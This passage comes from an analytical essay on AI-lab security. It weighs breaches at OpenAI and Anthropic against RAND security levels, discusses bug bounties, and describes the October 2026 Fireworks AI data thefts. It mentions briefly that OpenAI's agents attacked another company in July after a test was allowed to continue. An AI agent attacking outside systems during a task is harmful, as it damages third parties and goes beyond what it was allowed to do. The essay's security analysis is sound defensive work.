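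AI also affects how much protection each level gives. If it lets an opportunist do the work of a crime syndicate, a lab that met SL2 in 2024 would need some SL3 measures to stop the same class of attacker today. Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face attack gave a glimpse of what typical attackers would soon be able to do. He added that models anyone can download were only a few months behind the best ones in cybersecurity.

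Defenders have the same tools. Brockman said he asked a public OpenAI model to examine his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. A simple site with one owner is much easier to repair than a lab's systems, where a change can break other people's work, but the labs should at least be able to find excessive permissions this way.

### From breaches to preparedness

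RAND's 2024 security levels concern model weights, and there is no public evidence that any intruder in the eight cases in the table copied a frontier lab's weights. The intrusions therefore don't by themselves show that the labs are unprepared by that standard, since a lab could protect its weights at SL3 and still have its staff's chat messages stolen.

This is only a partial defence. RAND's levels cover the rest of a company's network because an intruder can start there and work towards the weights. Much of what the intruders reached, such as OpenAI's monorepo, also reportedly holds algorithmic secrets, so the newer levels for those secrets are the fairer test. One employee's account was enough to read files in a repository used across the company, which suggests that in July 2026 OpenAI fell short of the third level for at least the methods stored there.

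Even a good defence is likely to fail if it is attacked often enough. To use invented numbers, if a lab stops 95 in every 100 serious attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeds is about 87 per cent. RAND's levels describe a system that would "likely" stop a given class of attacker, so a lab can meet a level and still be breached occasionally. Knowing how many attempts failed would help a lot in judging a lab's defences, but labs rarely publish that number.

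How a breach happened is more informative than the fact that it did. A breach through a single unknown flaw in well-maintained software is mostly bad luck. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its agents' test continue was a failure of judgement, which better software alone would not have prevented.

The record also leaves out the most capable attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. None of the intrusions in the table looks like a top-priority state operation, but the public record would look the same if states had got in without anyone noticing.

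Security researchers' reports reveal flaws, but they can also show a recommended defence working, because RAND expects a lab to have a bug bounty from SL2 upwards. Cathedral tested Anthropic under such a programme and reported the flaws before any criminal is known to have used them. To that extent the programme worked, though this does not excuse the flaws. Hacktron's report is weaker evidence for OpenAI's programme, because the programme's rules excluded the forum where the researchers started.

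Counting breaches would also be a poor way to rank the labs. A lab that pays outsiders to find its flaws and publishes the results would have a worse public record than a lab with the same flaws that forbids testing and discloses nothing, even though its security would soon be better. OpenAI appears in this history far more often than Google DeepMind, but it has also had more leaks to the press, and the company its agents attacked in July disclosed the attack. OpenAI's security may be worse, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

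### The Fireworks AI breaches

Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which is not a frontier lab, are a useful comparison because ordinary criminals seem to have carried out at least the first. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, mostly models whose weights anyone can download.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders had used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts, and that investigators linked them to a well-known group that hacks for money. On 24 October, someone used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach the machines Fireworks uses for research and development. The company has not said who was responsible for the second breach.

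Both routes would be familiar to the labs. The intruders stole what one would expect criminals to want, such as billing information and the keys that customers' programs use. Criminals can resell access to AI models and leave the owner to pay. Greig reported that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

But the thieves also took parts of models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks said the first breach had exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts. Inc. Russia listed model weights among the compromised data. The weights were probably from customers' own versions of free models, which are worth much less than the weights of a leading lab's best system.

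Fireworks notified law enforcement and hired outside investigators, but its customers were told rather slowly what they had lost. Inc. Russia reported that the company noticed the second intrusion the day it happened. Notion, which makes software for organising notes and documents, first heard from Fireworks nine days later, on 2 November. The intruders then seemed to have reached only artificial test data. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), Notion did not have a final list of the stolen data until 8 November, and the list included users' conversations with its AI. Uber had to warn nearly 150,000 drivers that their personal data had been stolen.

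The delay kept Notion's users from replacing any passwords they had typed into a chat, because they did not know about the theft. OpenAI compares well on speed, since it announced the TanStack intrusion within two days.

The thefts from Fireworks also suggest that criminals will take model files when they can reach them, even files of modest value. So if no criminal has taken a frontier lab's weights, the reason is probably not a lack of interest, and the labs' extra protection for weights may be part of the explanation.
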